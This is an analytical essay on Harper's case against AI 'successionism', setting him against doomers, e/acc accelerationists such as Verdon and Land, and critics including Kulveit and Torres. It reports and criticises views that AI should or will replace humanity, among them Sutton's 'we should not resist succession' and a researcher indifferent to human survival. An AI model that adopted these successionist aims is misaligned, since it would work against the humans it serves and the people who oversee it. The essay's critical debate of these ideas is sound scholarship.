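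These objections seriously weaken the idea that being human settles how much someone's interests count. Grau, however, treats being human as one legitimate consideration among others, and he allows that a non-human could in some circumstances have a moral status equal to a human's or higher. The objections do much less to weaken the claim that people may refuse to be replaced. Loyalty becomes a vice mainly when it excuses harm to outsiders, and declining to build a successor harms no existing machine. We also don't usually think that a kinder and happier nation may take over the land of a worse one. If conscious AIs already existed, people might owe them a great deal, but it would not follow that people had to give way to them.

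Williams offers Harper a secular reason to resist replacement, one that would hold however far AI advances. But he does so without a theory of human nature, which undermines Harper's claim that a defence of humanity requires one. Loyalty to the species can't explain what is wrong with selling digital girlfriends to lonely people, because the customers remain human and alive. Harper still needs an account of how people ought to live to support that complaint.

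### Adam Kirsch and the weakness of secular humanism

Harper might point out that secular humanists have sometimes defended humanity rather feebly. In 2023 the poet and critic Adam Kirsch published a book about radical environmentalists and transhumanists who look forward to humanity's disappearance. Charles T. Rubin, who calls Kirsch's humanist credentials impeccable, reviewed it for *The New Atlantis* in "Humanity Does Not Strike Back." He expected a sharp rebuttal and found a surrender. Kirsch had decided that setting an arbitrary limit to progress would betray the humanist principles of freedom, reason and moral autonomy. He even came to admire the "high ethical ambitions" of people who want humanity to end, and in his last sentence he could only hope that we are not born into the final generation.

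This looks like good evidence for Harper, but Rubin draws a different lesson. He thinks Kirsch conceded too quickly that the advocates of extinction stand for freedom and reason, and he sees "plenty of space for even secular humanists to object". Some of his own reasons don't appeal to God. He argues that humanity's eventual extinction no more excuses hastening it than a person's eventual death excuses murder. He also asks "what's the point?" if our disappearance is the goal, because much of what people do makes sense only if others will come after them. They build institutions and raise children partly for descendants who will benefit from the work and carry it on.

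A successionist would answer that there will be descendants, only not biological ones. Truthdig quotes a writer who welcomes AIs as "the children of our minds". Rubin replies that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to us, and that the idea of a future is itself a human one. This is weaker than the rest of his case, since people have always worked for descendants whose lives they could not have imagined. Williams's kind of partiality provides a better reply. Parents who save for their children's education want those particular children to have it, and would not be consoled if the money went to a cleverer stranger.

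## How does his view differ from those of doomers and accelerationists?

Harper wants to defend humanity against machines, but he doesn't side with the doomers, who think advanced AI is likely to destroy or disempower us. In January 2024, more than two years before he warned of a digital successor species, he wrote an essay for The New York Times urging people not to panic about extinction. He also has little in common with accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible, because he wants governments to stop leaving AI development to companies.

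### The extinction panic of the 1920s

Harper uses "extinction panic" to mean a short, intense period of pessimism about humanity's survival. Rapid changes in science, technology and politics set off these panics, which fade as people get used to the changes. Some panics, such as the fears of famine and overpopulation in the 1960s and '70s, grew out of bad or misread science. Others, including the nuclear scares of the Cold War, had a real basis.

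Harper mainly compares the present with the 1920s, when people had just lived through a pandemic and a world war. In "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", published in September 1924, Winston Churchill wrote that mankind finally had the tools for "its own extermination". He wondered whether a bomb no bigger than an orange might one day destroy a block of buildings. H. G. Wells, far to Churchill's left, predicted further wars ending in "complete extinction" or a degradation beyond understanding. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought that if people learned to use the forces inside the atom, only divine intervention could save them.

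People also feared machines. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, intelligent robots realize they are superior to humans and wipe them out. The play so alarmed Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese biology professor, that he set out to build benevolent robots that would save humanity from hostile ones. Some AI companies now justify their work in much the same way, though Harper doesn't draw the parallel.

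He suggests that we can understand these episodes as elite panics, which are fears that powerful people create and spread when social change threatens their position. In the 1920s the elite included eugenicists, conservative politicians and socialist scientists. Today it includes politicians, executives and technologists. He argues that both groups believe human beings are fundamentally vicious and selfish.

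This may explain who spread the fear, but it doesn't show that the fear was mistaken. Churchill and Haldane belonged to an elite, but they were right about the bomb. Harper accepts that today's fears may have a basis too, and says the history should help people tell old alarmism from "very real fires".

The label also fits less well than it did. Fortune (2026) points out that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had no public backlash to build on when he left Google to warn about AI in May 2023. In February and March 2026, three separate opinion trackers found for the first time that a majority of Americans opposed data centers. That September, a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, went viral. People oppose data centers for many reasons, so those polls don't measure belief that AI threatens human extinction. Still, elites can hardly be the only people worried about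 AI now, even if insiders raised the alarm.

### Can fatalism bring disaster about?

Harper's main objection to doom is that it discourages people from working together to prevent disaster. If they believe that self-destruction is hard-wired into humanity, they have no reason to cooperate, so they look after themselves and make disaster more likely. He opens his essay with a student who asked over dinner, after a talk on climate justice, whether she would need to buy guns. She assumed catastrophe was coming and wanted only to protect the people she cared about. The speaker suggested that she worry more about growing vegetables.

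Harper contrasts this attitude with the Geneva Protocol, a ban on the use of chemical and biological weapons that governments signed less than a year after Churchill's essay. In the Second World War, armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields.

The example shows that people can act, but not that gloom stops them from acting. Churchill's warning was extremely gloomy, and the treaty came soon afterwards. Alarm may even have helped. Nor do all doomers use pessimism as an excuse to do nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky is extremely pessimistic, but Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* describes his life's work as an attempt to find out how anyone could make AI safe.

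Harper's warning applies better to another figure in the Palladium essay, the "doomer accelerationist", who works at a big AI lab and thinks the work will probably kill everyone, but speeds it up anyway because he has no better idea. The description comes from the writer's own conversations, so it doesn't show how many such people exist. But anyone who fits it is helping to cause the disaster he expects, partly because he thinks he can't prevent it.

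Harper and the doomers are closer on policy than his tone suggests. He wants well-funded government programmes and international cooperation that take AI "and other existential risks seriously", all of which a doomer could support. They disagree mainly about how confident anyone should be that things will go badly, and about whether humans can do better.

His weakest argument is that similar predictions have been wrong before. Nearly every generation has expected to be the last, he says, and all have been wrong. But people can examine the record only if humanity has survived, so they will always find that it has. He also notes that machines did not take over human life and labour as some people predicted in the 1920s, the 1960s and the 1980s. But the machines of those decades could do far less than today's, so the failure of those forecasts is weak evidence against the present one.

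In a newsletter accompanying the essay, The New York Times (2024) printed a more personal version of his case. Harper grew up near Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the worst nuclear accident in American history took place, and his grandparents had refused to evacuate. He wrote that the lesson of earlier panics is that "fatalism can be self-fulfilling. But stubborn optimism can be as well." He had just been discussing humanity's chances of reaching the 2120s, so he probably meant that hopeful people are readier to do what survival requires, though out of context the second sentence could be read as a warning about complacency.

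### What doomers and utopians share

Harper went further in an interview about the essay with Sean Illing, host of the Vox podcast The Gray Area. Vox released the conversation as *A brief history of extinction panics* in February 2024 and ran a written version in March. In *Are we in the middle of an extinction panic?*, Illing observes that people usually describe AI as either the beginning of the end of civilization or a shortcut to utopia. Harper thought there were real risks, but said that Silicon Valley was in the grip of "a science fiction ideology" and that people there drew many of their ideas about those risks from films such as *The Matrix*.

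Harper explained that scholars use "existential risk" for human extinction and also for anything else that would prevent humanity from "achieving its fullest potential". Failing to settle space or to create digital minds would count. A technologist who calls AI an existential risk may therefore be worried about losing a cosmic future rather than about anyone's death.

Harper defines "existential risk" correctly. According to Burning Shore's *Existential* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2002 to cover threats that would extinguish the human race or "radically clip its wings". Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* reports that some believers think humanity's potential includes a race of superior posthumans and computer simulations full of trillions of happy digital people.

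But the broad definition also covers fears that have nothing to do with science fiction, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. It would permanently limit humanity's potential without killing everyone, and people who don't care about digital minds can still dread it. Yudkowsky, however, is warning that people will die.

Harper also sees longtermism, the view that shaping the very long-run future is a key moral priority, as a search for meaning in what will last. If he is right, the same longing could produce both the fear that civilization will end early and the hope that it will fill the galaxy.

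This lets Harper reject both camps. He can want humanity to survive without wanting it to become a cosmic civilization, and he can take AI's dangers seriously without accepting that everything depends on the fate of trillions of future minds. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* makes a similar comparison using an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across. Accelerationism is about an inch from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by reason and evidence and worries a great deal about AI. Both are about three feet from AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers. Harper is closer to AI ethics than to the other two, though in 2026 he complained that critics who stick to such harms risk being "morally and philosophically shallow".

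However, sharing a hope with accelerationists does not make the doomers' fear unreasonable. Doomers may want the same future and still be right that the attempt to reach it will end in disaster.

### Which accelerationists want replacement?

The best-known accelerationists call their movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's launch to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

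*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from a theory in physics about the origin of life. According to this theory, matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and the universe favours arrangements that do this well. Jezos and bayeslord regard evolution, intelligence and capitalism as examples of the same process. They think regulation slows civilization down by reducing the variety that lets the process adapt. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help intelligence grow as fast as it can.

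This is very close to the belief in an evolutionary destiny that Harper attributes to many of Silicon Valley's leaders. According to the notes, the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and consciousness will have to move into something non-biological to spread to the stars.

A reader commented on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wants her nutrients to return to the ecosystem. The reader is right that a tendency in nature is not a reason to go along with it. Even if thermodynamics favoured a universe full of machines, people could still ask whether such a universe would be good.

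Yet Verdon doesn't predict that humans will disappear. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman asks him whether he worries that AI will replace humans. Verdon answers that people will most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside other AIs that have no biological basis. He expects the market to keep those AIs friendly, because people will pay only for the ones they find useful. He compares this to how people turned wolves into dogs.

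The comparison holds only while people do the choosing. If AIs ran most companies and did most of the buying, they would decide which AIs succeeded, and Verdon's argument gives no reason to expect them to choose ones that were good for humans. He also says civilization will converge on whatever arrangement produces the most growth. If AI alone grew faster than humans and AI together, his principle would favour AI alone. He doubts this would happen, but his philosophy gives him no reason to resist it if it did.

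Verdon refuses to estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone. He says the world is too chaotic for such forecasts and that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening futures. He most fears that a few companies and the government will jointly control AI, which he calls one of the biggest "existential risks". Harper also distrusts big technology companies, but he wants governments to do much more, which Verdon would regard as part of the danger.

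Many people who use the e/acc label have simpler aims. The Palladium essay distinguishes naive optimists, who say technology has always been good and AI will be the best yet, from "honest extinctionists", who expect machines to replace us and want to speed up anyway. It traces the extinctionists' ideas to the English philosopher Nick Land, who wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". Land thinks capitalism is already a kind of artificial intelligence that people cannot contain.

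In her Vox article on successionism, Sigal Samuel reports that e/acc has powerful admirers. Marc Andreessen named its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me". These examples show enthusiasm for speed, or at least for being associated with people who favor it, but they don't show that these men share Verdon's indifference to biology. In his own manifesto, Andreessen keeps humans in charge.

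Harper mentions neither e/acc nor Verdon in his 2024 and 2026 essays. In the first he refers in passing to "Silicon Valley doomers", and in the second he condemns "Silicon Valley extremism" without saying who the extremists are. The e/acc notes would have given him a much better target, since they directly state the belief he describes.

### Safety researchers against succession

Harper's contrast between Christian humanists and Silicon Valley leaves out people who work on AI safety and find succession appalling. In his 2025 LessWrong post *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous" and says they provide "moral cover" for evil.

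He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could probably get their way only by force or trickery. He says they also tend to slide from the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good to the bolder claim that the kinds likely to happen soon would be good. He also argues that people are still far from being as wise as they could become. If a much wiser humanity decided, after long reflection, to hand over to something else, that would be very different from competition between AI companies pushing humanity aside.

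Kulveit also argued against remainder humanism several months before Harper did. He wrote that defences that rest on denying what AI can do "will not survive as capabilities advance", and called for "smart, viable pro-human ideologies" instead. But Kulveit leaves open the possibility that humanity might choose a successor in the distant future, while Harper's belief in a human essence that technology must not encroach on leaves much less room for that.

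Most of the post explains why successionism spreads. One commenter objected that people should answer their opponents' arguments before analysing their psychology, and said that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had similar worries about the spread of doom. The commenter's objection also applies to Harper, who uses elite panic to explain why powerful people might fear extinction but doesn't show that their fear is mistaken.

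Kulveit's example shows that a person can both fear AI and be loyal to humanity, and that Harper has possible allies among people he might dismiss as doomers. But one post can't show how many safety researchers agree with Kulveit, and some of his colleagues reportedly would accept a sufficiently good successor.

### Torres's objection to the term "successionism"

In an October 2026 newsletter, Émile Torres complains that the term "AI successionism" makes AI successionists look like the only people in Silicon Valley who want something to replace our species. Torres thinks that rejecting AI successionism doesn't show that someone opposes such a replacement, since many who reject it still hope to become the posthumans who take over.

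Samuel met both kinds at one symposium in New York. A biologist was excited about merging with AI and thought that only a select group would make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company, who sat beside her, didn't mind if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on because AI had learned from human writing.

Torres distinguishes creating or becoming a posthuman species from letting that species replace humanity. Supporters of what Torres calls the "coexistence view" accept the first step but not the second. Torres considers coexistence hopeless because biological humans would have no useful role in a posthuman world and would use up resources that the posthumans wanted.

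That argument assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them. People look after elderly relatives and endangered animals without expecting to gain from it, and posthumans who had once been human might do the same. Even so, ordinary humans would depend entirely on the goodwill of much stronger beings, and a promise of coexistence would do little to protect them if that goodwill ended.

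The examples in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) vary in strength. Torres quotes Yudkowsky, the most famous doomer, as saying that posthumans might "clear all the humans off the earth" and leave it as a park. On another occasion, Yudkowsky said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring certain superintelligent AIs into existence. These remarks suggest that he objects less to humanity having a successor than to that successor being worthless.

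The case against Altman is more complicated. In 2017 he wrote that people could serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with it. He preferred merging because he thought it was how we would survive. Dario Amodei has written only that digital copies of human minds might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits, and that they would carry risks. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. The accusation against Amodei therefore rests on what Torres thinks such technology would lead to, which Amodei may not want.

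Torres also groups Yudkowsky and Andreessen together, although Yudkowsky wants to stop advanced AI and Andreessen wants to speed it up. An essay in Asterisk criticizes the grouping but grants that it can bring out philosophical ideas behind many of Silicon Valley's arguments. But the grouping is a poor guide to what people will do about AI in the next few years, when the difference between stopping it and speeding it up matters enormously.

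Harper's phrase "digital successor species" is loose enough to cover both groups, so it partly avoids Torres's complaint, but it also makes his accusation less specific.

### Can extinction fears be a panic if someone is planning a successor?

In 2024 Harper called the fear of extinction a panic, but in 2026 he accused powerful people of trying to create humanity's successor, which seems to give people a reason for that fear. His later essay doesn't mention the earlier one, so any reconciliation of the two is an inference.

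The two claims are compatible if the first is about forecasts and the second is about intentions. Richard Sutton has made both kinds of statement. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence", which is a forecast, and that "we should not resist succession", which is a judgement about what people ought to do. Harper could doubt the forecast and still reject the judgement.

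But a successor to humanity is more likely to be built if many of the world's richest and most capable people are trying to build one. The 1920s are a poor comparison in this respect, because audiences of *R.U.R.* feared robots that nobody knew how to make. If Harper believes his accusation, he should be more worried now than he was in 2024.

Harper could be more worried without taking back his essay, because by "panic" he meant the belief that humanity is beyond saving. In 2024 he told readers to stop treating the future as "foretold", and in 2026 he objected to technologists who think evolution has already decided what comes after us. On this view, doomers who are sure AI can't be stopped are too ready to leave the decision to fate, and so are accelerationists who are sure it shouldn't be.
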